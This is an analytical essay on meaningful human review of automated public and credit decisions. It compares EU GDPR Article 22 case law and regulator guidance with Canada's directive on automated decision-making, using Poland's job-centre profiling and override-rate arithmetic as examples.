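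Democratic approval is the least convincing part of the proposal. Elected bodies don't always protect unpopular groups, and a council under pressure to cut welfare fraud might approve a tool that refuses too many claims. Approval is also slow, while vendors update their models every few months, so an agency would need a rule about which updates require a new vote.

The demand for evidence is much easier to defend, and a basic test needn't be expensive. An agency could take 100 closed disability claims for which appeals have established the correct outcome, including 20 that the tool gets wrong. Twenty officers would each decide all 100, seeing the tool's recommendation on a different half. If officers did no better with the tool than without it, or accepted most of its wrong refusals, the agency would find out before the tool had harmed anyone.

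### Assuming that overseers will fail

A test before launch can't show how officers will behave a year later if the backlog has doubled and the best of them have left. Laux's proposal in *Institutionalised distrust* deals better with this problem. He draws on democratic theory, in which a well-designed constitution limits officeholders' powers, makes them give reasons, and lets courts and voters correct them, rather than relying on them to be wise and honest. Laux argues that human oversight of AI needs the same safeguards, and sets out six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

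In a benefits office, collective decision-making could mean that a second officer decides a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Justification could mean that an officer gives a short reason whether she agrees with the tool or overrides it, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice. Periodical mandates could mean that officers rotate out of reviewing before it becomes a habit, and that the agency's permission to use the tool expires unless renewed.

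Green would rightly ask whether such measures work. Skitka's two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, so a second officer at the same screen may add cost without reducing errors. The two proposals fit together well, because Laux's checks would produce the continuing evidence that Green wants. For instance, each disagreement between the two officers in the random sample identifies a claim that somebody should review again.

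Both instruments allow a second reviewer, but only the AI Act's rule for biometric identification requires one. An agency that bought the software to save officers' time has an obvious reason not to add a second reviewer when it doesn't have to.

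## What counts as real human review, and what follows when it is missing?

European regulators treat human review as real when reviewers have the authority, information, time and skill to change a result, and when the organisation checks whether they catch mistakes. An EU organisation without such review may have made a fully automated decision, which the GDPR often forbids. A refused applicant in Canada is in a weaker position, because a court will mostly ask whether the refusal itself was reasonable and fair, and only the government can discipline a department for breaking the directive.

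### What regulators look for

The EDPS organised its 2025 report on human oversight around assumptions it considers too optimistic. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. A welfare tool could do this when official income records conflict with a claimant's declaration, but only if somebody has built it to recognise the conflict and stop. Another is that a decision isn't automated as long as a person supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the organisation treat the system as if it acted alone and plan its oversight accordingly.

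The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a wish to protect the people affected. Managers have a lot of influence over the last condition. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

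The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) turns the report into a self-assessment for EU institutions. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance applies more widely, to any organisation whose decisions might fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), sets out detailed criteria. The final version followed in July 2025 and covers people, technology and design, process, and governance (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). Neither regulator offers its criteria as a test that an organisation can formally pass.

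| | EDPS checklist | Dutch consultation draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The job description mentions overriding, and reviewers can halt the whole system without reprisal | The reviewer may overrule a result, does so when necessary, and isn't punished for a mistake |
| Information | Plain-language reasons and confidence scores | Relevant facts beyond those the algorithm used, and a way to correct its data |
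| Time | A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during oversight | Enough time for the kind of decision, with no universal figure |
| Competence | Knowledge of the field, training on known failures, and periodic tests without the system | Ability to make the decision unaided, and a general understanding of the algorithm |
| Monitoring | Override records, error-detection rates, planted errors and sampled decisions | Override counts as a starting point, planted errors, and complaints |

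The Dutch draft gives an example of a reviewer who has authority but can't use it. Software flags an employee as underperforming, and the manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown her how to change anything in the system. The EDPS's "stop-the-line" power addresses errors that recur across files. An officer who notices the same mistake in five files can correct those five, but the tool will keep making it in her colleagues' files until somebody switches it off. Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't protect the officer from an angry manager if she stops the system.

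Most of what the EDPS lists helps the reviewer understand the system, while the Dutch authority puts more weight on facts about the person. An algorithm might treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has just misplaced a comma, or draw a wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. The Dutch criterion matters more for the applicant with multiple sclerosis, because her officer needs the neurologist's letter more than a confidence score.

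The Dutch authority also considers the order in which information appears. A reviewer who first sees the label "potential fraudster" will judge the rest of the file in that light, and a score in red may have a similar effect. Adding more information can also cause problems, because a reviewer can't absorb hundreds of data points and a request for more documents can burden the applicant.

Neither regulator specifies how long a review should take. The Dutch authority rightly considers that no single amount of time would suit every decision, but an organisation can still set its own maximum, as the EDPS recommends, and an inspector can then check whether the organisation keeps to it. The Dutch authority also asks whether reviewers must complete a minimum number of cases a day. Many offices set such targets, which discourage careful review.

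One person may not know both disability law and statistics. The Dutch authority accepts a "team in the loop", in which the officer works with a colleague who understands the algorithm. Having staff regularly decide cases without the tool would also help with the Allegheny County researchers' concern that new staff might never learn to decide cases for themselves.

Monitoring has a drawback that the other criteria don't. The Dutch authority warns that reviewers may become less willing to question an algorithm if they know someone is watching how they use it. This happened in Poland's job centres.

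### Poland's job centres

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a simple scoring system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". The software used 24 pieces of data, some from registration and some from an interview in which a clerk chose answers from fixed lists. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third, about 30 per cent of the total, had the most serious difficulties and in practice got very little. The clerk could accept or reject the result.

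Clerks rarely overrode the system's results. AlgorithmWatch reports early statistics in which they did so in just under 1 per cent of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports a correction rate below 4 per cent. The figures may differ because the first covers only the system's early period.

It would be easy to conclude that the clerks trusted the software, but they didn't. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The clerks had other reasons to agree with it:

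- They lacked the time to consider each result.
- They had to justify a profile only when it differed from the one the software recommended.
- Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer reportedly warned them that the ministry would check corrections and make them explain themselves.
- Some local managers discouraged overrides or prohibited them.

The EDPS had these advisers in mind when it described overseers with formal authority and little chance to use it. The Polish clerks had the final say over every profile, so the arrangement would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to decide.

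The official figures also missed some real human judgment. Clerks sometimes changed the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, describe as working around the system without openly correcting it. These cases look like agreement in the records, so the low override rate does not distinguish clerks who thought hard about a jobseeker's needs from those who clicked "accept" without looking.

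The clerks' workaround may have helped individual jobseekers, but it hid the system's faults from anyone who might have fixed them. It also depended on the clerk's goodwill and knowledge of which answers produced the second profile, so one jobseeker might have got training while another with the same problems did not.

Clerks could not have fixed the design, however carefully they reviewed each case. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents and found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15, and estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. The law required help that suited each person's needs, but the ministry had done no statistical analysis of needs. A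 clerk could see that a profile was wrong for the woman in front of her, but she couldn't see the quota behind it.

The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the law itself, not a ministerial regulation, had to set out which personal data the system used. The government then abolished profiling. The jobseekers had been in a much weaker position than the Commissioner, because the profiling law gave them no right to demand human intervention or challenge the computer's decision.

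### What an override rate can prove

An override rate measures how often people disagreed with the software. To find out how many of the software's mistakes they caught, an office also has to know how many there were.

Suppose officers review 1,000 recommendations and override 10, about the override rate in the early Polish statistics. If 50 recommendations were wrong, the officers caught at most 10 of them, or 20 per cent. They caught fewer if some of the overrides reversed correct recommendations. In general, the share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

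| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Most errors that 10 overrides could catch | Fewest errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 (100%) | 0 |
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 |
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 190 |

An excellent office and a terrible one could therefore have the same override rate. At the other Polish figure of 4 per cent, officers would make 40 overrides and could have caught at most 80 per cent of the 50 errors. In each of these cases, they could also have caught none, because every override could have been a mistake.

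The calculation for Poland can't go any further because counting wrong profiles requires knowing which profile each person should have had, and the ministry had never worked that out.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often VioGén is wrong. Officers could in principle be catching every error if it is wrong in 5 per cent of cases or fewer, but they miss at least three-quarters of the errors if it is wrong in 20 per cent. The EDPS treats the figure as a reason to ask whether officers judge independently, and it supports little more than that.

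A high override rate is ambiguous too. The EDPS takes the view in its checklist that a system that needs frequent human correction has a faulty design and shouldn't be used, which is close to Green's argument about overrides. But officers might also often override a sound system because they distrust it, as the hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. The remedy then would be to give officers better information or less discretion.

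The EDPS also lists override frequency among the possible performance indicators for oversight. It is reasonable to record but would make a bad target, because an officer required to reverse 5 per cent of recommendations could pick the files at random.

Override rates are most useful for comparisons. If two offices handle similar claims, but officers in one reverse 6 per cent of refusals and officers in the other reverse none, a manager should find out why. A sudden fall in the rate after a software update may mean that the tool improved, or that the new screen hides the override button. The Dutch authority is right to treat the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation.

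### Measuring what reviewers miss

An office can measure missed errors by planting some or by having people decide the same cases again.

Airport security has long used the first method. Software unpredictably inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and the screener learns immediately whether she found or missed each one. The Dutch authority calls its version "mystery shopping" and suggests introducing misleading data or outputs that the reviewer should reject. As with AESIA's forced-error mode, the office knows about these errors in advance. The EDPS likewise insists that the exercise must not harm anyone.

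Suppose a benefits office plants 40 errors over a few months and its officers catch 10. The office would estimate that they catch 25 per cent of errors of that kind. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 40 per cent, but even 40 per cent would be alarming. The office would learn far more from this test than from its override rate.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If the office plants a claim with an income of €1 million, it will learn whether officers notice absurd numbers, but not whether they notice that the tool undervalues evidence of fluctuating illness. The office could make the exercise more realistic by reusing mistakes found on appeal.

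In the second method, another officer decides a random sample of files without seeing the first decisions, which reveals the errors that actually occur. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second officer sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. This is quicker, but she may defer to the first decision.

Re-deciding cases takes a lot of work. If the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the office has to re-decide about 800 files to find 40 of the errors. When the second officer disagrees with the first, either may be wrong, so someone more senior would have to settle it.

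The sample should include approvals as well as refusals, as the EDPS recommends. People seldom complain when an office wrongly pays them, so complaints reveal wrongful refusals much better than wrongful payments. Sampling also comes too late for some people. A claimant whose refusal turns out to be wrong six months later may already have lost her home, and those outside the sample may never hear about the problem. When a sample uncovers a pattern, the office should reopen the other files that fit it.

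De-Arteaga and colleagues could judge the Allegheny County hotline workers' overrides because they recalculated the faulty scores. They could also check the outcomes of calls. Before the county adopted the tool, 18 per cent of investigated calls led it to accept a family for services, and another 19 per cent concerned families with a case already open. But this check works only for calls that someone investigated. Similarly, a benefits office learns that a refusal was wrong mainly when the claimant appeals, and it learns nothing about claimants who gave up.

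To avoid the fear that Polish clerks felt, an office could use these results first to improve its training and screens, and reserve discipline for people who refuse to look at the files at all. The EDPS similarly recommends looking for the causes of a failure rather than a scapegoat. That would be harder in an office where the same manager runs the tests and decides on promotions.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

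Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three grounds on which an organisation may still make such a decision: it needs the decision for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

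Human review therefore has two functions under Article 22. Meaningful review before a decision takes that decision outside the article, while review afterwards is a safeguard for someone whom a machine has already refused. Organisations have a strong incentive to claim meaningful prior review, since it frees them from the whole article. European data protection authorities warned in their joint guidelines that an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement".

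Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued in court that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. The ruling is one of the clearest European examples of a court examining what human reviewers actually did, not just their formal role.

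The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and said that it supplied the score while the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, and the agency that had the explanation would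 not be required to give it to her.

The ruling could matter to the applicant with multiple sclerosis. Suppose the vendor runs the disability tool on its own servers and sends the agency her score of 41. If officers refuse almost everyone below 50, the vendor's scoring may be the automated decision. If the agency runs the tool itself, she can argue more simply that the agency made the decision automatically and the officer added nothing.

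In this legal argument, an override rate of 1 per cent is decent evidence that officers draw strongly on the score, although it can't show that they miss errors. It isn't conclusive, because an officer might read every file, form her own view and find that the tool is nearly always right. The GDPR makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating compliance, so the organisation would want evidence such as provisional decisions that officers recorded before they saw the score.

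An accurate tool can therefore fall under Article 22 because officers sensibly follow it. The article doesn't automatically ban such a tool. The agency can ask lawmakers to authorise it with proper safeguards, which is more honest than employing an officer just to confirm its refusals.

National courts and regulators have begun to work out what organisations need to show. The Dutch data protection authority cites a 2023 Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct their staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically. In its advice to the Dutch government, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select people for closer checks without a specific law. They must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, and a person must then make a meaningful assessment.

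In a letter of 8 August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan to meet four conditions, including that selection as a risk should have significant effects only after meaningful human intervention. In a policy response, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, lists the regulator's concerns about its selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention didn't always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst couldn't yet prove that it did, which amounts to much the same thing when an organisation keeps poor records.

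The Court of Justice ruled again on the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

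The Dutch authority published draft guidelines on such explanations on 21 April 2026 (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, 2026, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*). According to Hogan Lovells, the draft separates general explanations of the process from specific ones. The explanations are meant to let people check whether the organisation used accurate data lawfully, and then ask for a human or challenge the result.

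In its November 2025 package, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it. This proposal is separate from the Omnibus on AI that lawmakers adopted in July 2026. The proposed change would make it easier for lenders to defend automated loan decisions, though applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards. It would also give lenders less reason to employ token reviewers, because they would have less to gain from pretending that a human had decided.

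### Penalties and remedies

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Canada's directive, 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the duty applies | Since May 2018 | From December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring | Since April 2020 for new systems |
| Who enforces it | Data protection authorities and courts | Market surveillance authorities | The Treasury Board |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None |
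| What the applicant can get | Human intervention, an explanation and possibly compensation | An explanation, and a way to complain to the regulator | An explanation of a refusal from Level II, and any appeal that already exists |

Under both EU laws, the maximum fine is usually the higher of the two amounts, but the AI Act uses the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. These limits will matter more to a bank than to a benefits office, because national law may exempt the benefits office from fines.

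The GDPR is more useful to the applicant at the moment. It already applies, she can complain to a regulator whose job is to protect people like her, and she can claim compensation in court. She would have to prove that she suffered damage, since the Court of Justice has held that a breach alone is not enough. Proving damage should not be difficult if the agency wrongly stopped her income for five months. Proving that the missing review caused the refusal could be difficult if the agency argues that a careful officer would have refused her too.

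The AI Act gives the applicant no such claim for compensation, but she keeps her right to an explanation under Article 86 even if an officer reviewed her case, because the article covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an agency that proves its officer properly reviewed the case avoids Article 22 and some of the duties to explain. The Article 86 right will probably matter little before December 2027, because the rules for high-risk systems start late.

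A regulator enforcing Article 14 can also examine the vendor's screen, ask for test results and require corrections before anyone has suffered a wrong decision. Under the GDPR, questions about human involvement often reach a court only after a refusal, and only if the person suspects that software was involved. Early inspection would have been the better way to discover the problems in Poland, where outsiders took years to obtain the scoring rules.

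### Canadian courts and immigration software

Under Canadian law, the decision itself matters much more than how the software and the officer divided the work. The leading example is *Haghshenas v. Canada*, 2023 FC 464, in which an officer refused an Iranian man a work permit to start a business in Canada because the officer wasn't satisfied that the man would leave at the end of his stay.

The applicant argued that the process was unfair because the immigration department had used Chinook, a tool that displays application information in a spreadsheet-like format so officers can work faster. The department has maintained that Chinook doesn't use AI or make decisions. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which may not have been accurate, but found that an officer had made the decision. He judged the decision on whether it was reasonable and fair. Setting it aside because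 of the software would "elevate process over substance", he wrote, and he dismissed the case.

The judge was partly right. A court should overturn an unreasonable refusal whether a person or a machine produced it, and an officer's use of a spreadsheet doesn't necessarily make a sound refusal unjust. But the judge treated the officer's formal role as settling who made the decision. A European court applying the SCHUFA ruling would ask how heavily the officer had relied on what the software showed him.

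Canada began introducing automation in immigration decisions after changes to the law in 2015, according to *Revisiting ‘who gets in’*. The government claims its new tools do not change how officers decide. *Haghshenas* doesn't confirm this, because the judge considered the use of AI irrelevant and so had no need to test the claim. The decision also came from a single Federal Court judge and concerned Chinook, which works differently from the visa-triage tool.

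Canadian courts still give applicants some protection against careless review. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Vavilov*, an official's reasons must justify the outcome in light of the law and the evidence, and address the person's central arguments. If the Canadian department refused the applicant with multiple sclerosis without mentioning her neurologist's letter, she would have a good argument that the refusal was unreasonable. She wouldn't need to know what score the tool gave her, or to prove that the officer had followed it blindly. In this respect she is better off than a European applicant who has to show that the officer played no real part.

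The protection is less reliable if software also writes the reasons. A language model can write a refusal letter that cites the neurologist's letter and explains why it wasn't persuasive, even if no officer has read either document. A judge who sees only the finished record might find the refusal reasonable.

Even if she wins, she may not get the benefit. The court usually sends the case back to another officer, who could be using the same tool. Court is also slow and expensive, and someone challenging an immigration decision first needs the court's permission to bring the case.

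Applicants can do better when they challenge evidence that software produced. In *Barre v. Canada*, 2022 FC 1078, a tribunal had stripped two women of refugee status after the government used photo comparisons to argue that they were Kenyans who had entered the country as students. The women suspected that officials had used facial recognition software, and the government refused to disclose how it had found the matches. The Federal Court set the decision aside, partly because the tribunal had accepted this secrecy without adequate support. The software mattered because the reliability of the photo match was central to the case. A lawyer for a refused benefits applicant might similarly get further by arguing that a particular score is unreliable than by objecting to automation in general.

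### Can an applicant rely on the directive?

*Haghshenas* didn't settle whether an applicant can rely on the directive in court. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so she can't simply argue that the refusal of her application is invalid because the department broke the directive. She has at least three indirect arguments.

Her best argument is probably *legitimate expectation*, a doctrine under which an official who promises a certain procedure may have to follow it. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that published government guidelines could create such an expectation if they were clear, unambiguous and unqualified. The directive's rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV is fairly clear. The government could reply that the directive is an instruction to departments, not a promise to applicants. Even if she won, an officer could review the same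 file and refuse her again, because the doctrine protects only the procedure.

She could also use the directive as evidence of what a reasonable department would do. Canadian courts have treated internal guidelines as helpful, though not binding, when assessing whether a decision was reasonable. This argument could work well if the department ignored a safeguard directly relevant to her case, such as the explanation she should have received with the refusal.

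Her third argument would rest on the statute that gives the power to decide. If Parliament gave that power to an official and software exercised it, the decision may be unlawful even if the directive permits it. This argument is weak in immigration cases because the statute expressly allows automated systems to make decisions. It would be stronger under a disability-benefit statute without such a clause. But the department would point to the officer's name on the refusal, and she would again have to prove that the officer had done nothing.

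None of these arguments helps much at Level II, where the directive allows a system to decide alone. An applicant could still complain about a missing notice or explanation, but she couldn't claim that the department had promised human involvement in her decision.

### Who enforces the directive?

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive, the consequences of a breach can include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. An official could in principle face discipline, and a department could face closer supervision. If the 2025 amendments removed this section, as the 2024 draft did, the Board would still have its general powers under the act.

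These measures apply between the Treasury Board and its departments and don't involve the applicant. The directive requires the department to tell her about "any applicable recourse options that are available", which means appeals that already exist under other rules. It doesn't create an appeal if the program has none.

No outside body can order a department to comply with the directive. The privacy commissioner can investigate how a department handles personal information, and the auditor general can examine its systems and report to Parliament, but neither can force the department to give an officer more time or a better screen. The government writes the rules, decides what to do when a department breaks them, and benefits from the savings that automation brings. If the Treasury Board ignores a breach, an applicant has no independent regulator to turn to.

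There is little public evidence on compliance, and most of it concerns documents. Anyone can check whether a department has published an impact assessment or a summary of its peer review. It is much harder to find a system that never got a required assessment, because the public would have learned about the system from that assessment.

The 2023 text also requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient each system is in meeting the program's objectives. A department can satisfy this with figures on speed, like those the immigration department gave for its visa tool. It doesn't have to measure or publish how often officers catch the tool's mistakes. The auditor general could measure this without any change to the directive, by having experienced officers decide a few hundred of one department's closed files again without seeing the software's answer.
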